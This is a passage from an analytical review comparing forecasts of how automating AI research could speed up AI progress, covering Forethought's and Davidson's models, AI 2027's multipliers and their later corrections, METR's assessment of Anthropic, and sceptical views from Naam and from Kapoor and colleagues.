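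Even then, the acceleration may be brief. In the model, r falls by the same amount with every doubling of efficiency and reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit, and progress then slows. At the median values, most of the speed-up therefore comes from the initial eightfold jump.

| Amount of progress | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
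|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 60% | 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 20% | 10% |

A year's worth of progress means one year of overall AI progress at the recent rate, and about three such years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Software supplied about half of that recent progress, and without new chips it has to supply all of it. Three years of progress in one therefore requires software to improve six times as fast as before, on average over the year. An initial eightfold speed-up is enough if it doesn't fade much. Ten years of progress in one requires software to improve twenty times as fast on average, for a total efficiency gain of about ten-billion-fold, and in many simulations software reaches its limit before gaining that much.

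The range for the initial speed-up rests largely on small surveys. The five researchers in the earlier interviews gave overall estimates equivalent to a 10x speed-up in software, but their estimates for separate sources of improvement came to 28x when multiplied together. Forethought has little confidence in the exact numbers. It is more confident that progress could easily be three times as fast for a year, and that thirty times as fast would require a major change in how AI works.

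### If the acceleration can't sustain itself

In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson works out the case in which r is below 1 and the supply of chips keeps growing at a steady rate. Automation still helps in two ways. Computing power, rather than hiring, limits how fast the research workforce grows, and larger training runs make each AI researcher more productive. The feedback loop then multiplies this growth by 1/(1 − r), just as the earlier loop of strength s multiplied growth by 1/(1 − s).

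With Davidson's best guesses, software progress becomes 3.3 times as fast and overall progress 2.1 times as fast. If r were 0.5, for example, the loop would contribute a factor of 2 and the faster-growing workforce a factor of 1.65.

The calculator compares steady growth rates, so it leaves out the temporary burst of progress when a huge AI workforce first arrives. METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled. That is already close to the speed-up Davidson expects from full automation, although people still direct Anthropic's research. Either some of Anthropic's gain is temporary or Davidson's inputs are too conservative.

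### AI 2027's multipliers

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its coding and reaches superintelligence within a year. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) sets out the calculations behind the scenario. It expresses the speed-up as a multiplier, which is how many times faster software improves than it would if researchers had no AI newer than 2024. Training compute barely increases in either case.

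| AI system | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next system | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5x | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25x | 19 years | 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250x | 95 years | 2 months |
| Superintelligence | 2,000x | | |

A superhuman AI researcher does the job of the best human researcher 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 copies for every researcher it employs. Kokotajlo and Lifland get the last column by dividing the human time by the multiplier as it rises. For example, 19 years of human work would take nine months at a constant 25x, but it takes about four months because the multiplier climbs to 250x along the way.

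To get the 25x figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland first imagined that everyone at the company worked 30 times as fast. Each researcher would have a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. Based on informal polls, they guessed that this would cut the pace to 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a speed-up of about 7x. They multiplied this by 3 for 30 times as many researchers, and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best. Then they roughly halved the result, because copies of one AI system share blind spots, and arrived at 26x.

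Kokotajlo and Lifland also started from the interviews that Forethought used, in which researchers typically estimated a fivefold overall speed-up. They doubled this to convert it to a software speed-up, multiplied by 2.5 for talent, and got 24x. The agreement between the two results is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the same factor of 2.5, from a survey of eight people. When Kokotajlo and Lifland instead listed every source of improvement and multiplied them, they got 417x. They rejected that as too high, although the same method had produced their 5x for a superhuman coder.

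The larger multipliers are extrapolated from differences between human researchers to AI systems far more capable than any human. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. The eight researchers' median guess was that a company whose staff all had its best researcher's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one whose staff all had its median researcher's. The superintelligent AI researcher is defined as being ahead of the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median, so its multiplier is higher by a factor of 3.25², or about 10, which gives 250x. Another step of similar size would multiply this by about 18, but Kokotajlo and Lifland expected diminishing returns and used 8, which gives 2,000x.

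The forecasters acknowledge that they rely heavily on intuition, and their ranges are very wide. The 80% interval for the last step runs from 2.4 to 1 million years of human work.

The *AI 2027* forecast starts close to Davidson and Houlden's, though its final numbers are much larger. Davidson and Houlden think their automated workforce most resembles *AI 2027*'s superhuman coder. They give it a median speed-up of 8x, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 5x. The forecasts then diverge because they differ on how far AI researchers surpass human ones and how much that helps.

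### Correcting the model

The AI Futures Project replaced its models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) lists several mistakes in the old forecast of when AI would automate coding. The old model assumed that if AI permanently doubled research output, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, but the boost to growth from a fixed uplift fades over time. The model also ignored the compute needed for experiments, and a programming error exaggerated how much early AI systems would help. With these problems fixed and slower growth expected in staff and chips, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

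In the new model, progress after automation depends mainly on research taste, because faster coding soon leaves researchers waiting for chips, while better taste gets more out of each experiment. In 38% of simulations, improvements in taste alone would be enough to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research come sooner than the last. In the median simulation, with taste alone, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before, but growing compute and better coding also help.

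Eli Lifland used the model to estimate how long it would take to get from fully automated coding to superintelligence. He gave a 30% chance of less than a year and a 60% chance of less than three years. The simulations alone gave 26% and 43%. He raised those figures partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips.

The group then moved its dates earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group added a simpler method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made coders twice as fast, that the gain above 1x was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to 20x. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings. At five months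 each, that is 21 months, which puts full automation in spring 2028.

### Forecasts since METR's assessment

In November 2026, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They used several methods:

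| Method | Expected date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work that AI does | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

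The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than agreement among five independent forecasts would be, because most of the methods use data from one company. The February date is also fragile because it relies on the very few simulations in which AI speeds up progress by November 2026 as much as METR's figures imply. In those simulations, nearly everything goes unusually fast. If the model missed METR's result because its structure is wrong, those simulations are a poor guide to later progress.

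Weaknesses in METR's evidence also weaken the forecasts. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned sale of shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

Cotra draws an even more dramatic conclusion from the same report, that a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. This requires the feedback loop to compound, meaning that each gain in capability speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. To see how much depends on this, suppose that progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and that the pace rises by a fixed percentage every time AI completes what used to be a year's progress.

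| Rise in pace after each old year's worth of progress | Old years of progress in the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 10% | 2.1 |
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 100% | no limit |

If each year's worth of progress raises the pace of progress by 100%, successive years' worth take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, and infinitely many fit into one year. Compounding makes almost no difference over the next year if the rise is 10%.

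METR's doubling alone isn't enough to tell which row is closest. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the details. The extrapolation also assumes that faster progress on well-specified tasks carries over to the rest of AI research, and then to other fields.

Others who accept METR's finding are more cautious about the date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier in the year had expected it to take most of a decade.

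### The case for a smaller effect

Naam argued in September 2026 that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5–10 times as strong to sustain itself. He expects AI to keep improving very fast by the standards of other technologies, but without a sudden explosion. He argues that companies have had to increase their resources exponentially just to maintain the pace of progress, and that much of AI's help may therefore go into preventing a slowdown. He also argues, partly from the OpenAI data discussed earlier, that gains in real research are much smaller than the figures for AI use suggest.

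Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5–10 times as strong to reach a strength of 1, which puts its present strength at 0.1–0.2. By the formula 1/(1 − s), a loop that strong would eventually make progress only 1.1–1.25 times as fast as people alone could. METR's figures imply that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to a strength of about 0.4. Naam therefore probably underestimated the loop, at least at Anthropic, unless much of the company's speed-up turns out to be temporary. He could still be right that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because a loop with a strength of 0.4 would need to be 2.5 times as strong to do so. Cotra's extrapolation, however, requires the loop's strength to have passed 1 already or to pass it soon.

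In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and accept that AI may automate AI research, but they don't assume that superintelligence follows. They think how soon AI changes society will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt than on capability. They also see a growing gap between AI's abilities on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks.

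They don't offer a multiplier, and METR's finding doesn't contradict them. If progress doubles only on well-specified tasks, the gap they describe widens. Their argument counts against forecasts that treat every gain in effective compute as a gain in general ability. It counts much less against a forecast that AI will get better at improving algorithms, because a developer can use a better algorithm without waiting for society to adapt.

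Even a smaller speed-up would not make AI's effects small. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubts that discussions of AI safety should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near. Two months earlier, in his introduction to Naam's article, he wrote that AI was already superhuman in many respects and would look "godlike" by 2040 with or without such an explosion.

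### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and most of the others were academics. Seventeen described much the same path to automation, in which AI would first speed up coding, then carry out parts of research projects on its own, and finally run whole projects. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

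They disagreed about what would happen after automation. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers may know more, since they can use unreleased models, but people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join those companies. The team invited 182 researchers, finding some through their papers on self-improvement and others through personal contacts, so the sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously.

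The interviews produced no typical estimate of the speed-up. One researcher at a leading company imagined an early stage in which AI tools made coding five times as fast. By mid-2026, code output per person at Anthropic had risen more than fivefold, though productivity probably rose less. Half of the 20 researchers with a clear view expected companies to keep a model for internal use if it could speed up AI research. A year later, Anthropic announced that it would do this with Model 2.

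METR also ran a pilot forecasting study, and explained in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* that on recent trends AI agents might match people at difficult research projects lasting months in "under a decade". The trend has since become steeper. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and three months of full-time work is about 500 hours. If horizons doubled every three and a half months, they would reach 500 hours in the autumn of 2027. AI agents would then have an even chance of completing tidy software tasks that take a person three months, which is easier than matching a researcher on a messy project of the same length.

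### How earlier forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade it. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace when averaged over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, and the median prediction was at 84%. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%.

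The same group announced in November that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario, although in August AI's contribution to research had been well behind the other measures. Three months of better models are unlikely to explain the whole change. Much of it reflects a new estimate of how much AI was already helping, so forecasters had been unsure of AI's current contribution as well as its future one.

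The December 2025 corrections also look less successful in hindsight. They removed real mistakes from the old model but made the group expect much less help from AI before coding was fully automated. If METR is right, the corrected model's estimate of that help proved too low in less than a year. The old model's more aggressive forecast may have been closer to the truth only because one error happened to offset another.

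Naam saw no sign of a runaway acceleration five weeks before METR reported its doubling. A doubling is not necessarily a runaway acceleration, but it is more than his estimate of the loop would suggest. He had warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he might be doing the same. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities remain untested because they apply only once AI has taken over all the research.

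### Disagreements about numbers and about capability

| Forecast | What gets faster | Computing power | Result | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Software, converted into overall progress | Fixed | 60% chance of at least 3 years' progress in one | Initial speed-up, and how far software is from its limit |
| Davidson's calculator | Software and overall progress | Grows steadily | 3.3x for software, 2.1x overall | Growth of the AI workforce, and r |
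| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Software | Almost fixed | 25x, later 250x and 2,000x | Value of research taste beyond the human range |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* | Software research | Grows, but more slowly than before | Lifland's 30% chance of superintelligence within a year of automated coding | How quickly research taste improves |
| Cotra | Overall progress | Grows at its old rate | Superintelligence within a year, if gains compound | How much each gain raises the pace |

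Forecasters disagree partly about how much researchers would slow down with a tenth of the compute, how much more a company would achieve if everyone were as good as its best researcher, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Better data could settle these questions, and forecasters who agreed on the answers would get much more similar multipliers.

The forecasts disagree more fundamentally about r. Davidson and Houlden put it at 1.2, while Kokotajlo and Lifland get about 4. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years of research to build an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and that people would need five more to build a superhuman one. Over those five years, the total research done rises by half, or 0.58 doublings, and the value of the AI's work rises fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If people needed ten more years instead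 of five, r would be 2.3.

Davidson and Houlden start from algorithmic efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland think this misses the value of abilities that older methods could not have reached with any amount of compute. In their example, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. On their view, a new algorithm can be worth more than any multiple of compute, and r has no obvious upper limit. Davidson raises r to allow for new abilities, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider the adjustment too small. More data on efficiency would not resolve the disagreement, which is about whether efficiency is the right measure.

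Forecasters also disagree about which abilities AI needs in order to speed up its own development. Patel points out that AI has solved famous mathematical problems without showing much ability to ask important new questions. He thinks this limitation matters less in AI research, where a company mainly wants a method that measurably improves its models and doesn't need a new theory to explain it. AI could then make a lot of progress through persistence and wide knowledge. He cites an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

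If Patel is right, the gap between verifiable and open-ended work that Kapoor and colleagues describe would do little to slow the feedback loop. Epoch AI's October test is some evidence against his view, because its goal was measurable and the models that had not seen the human method still fell far short.
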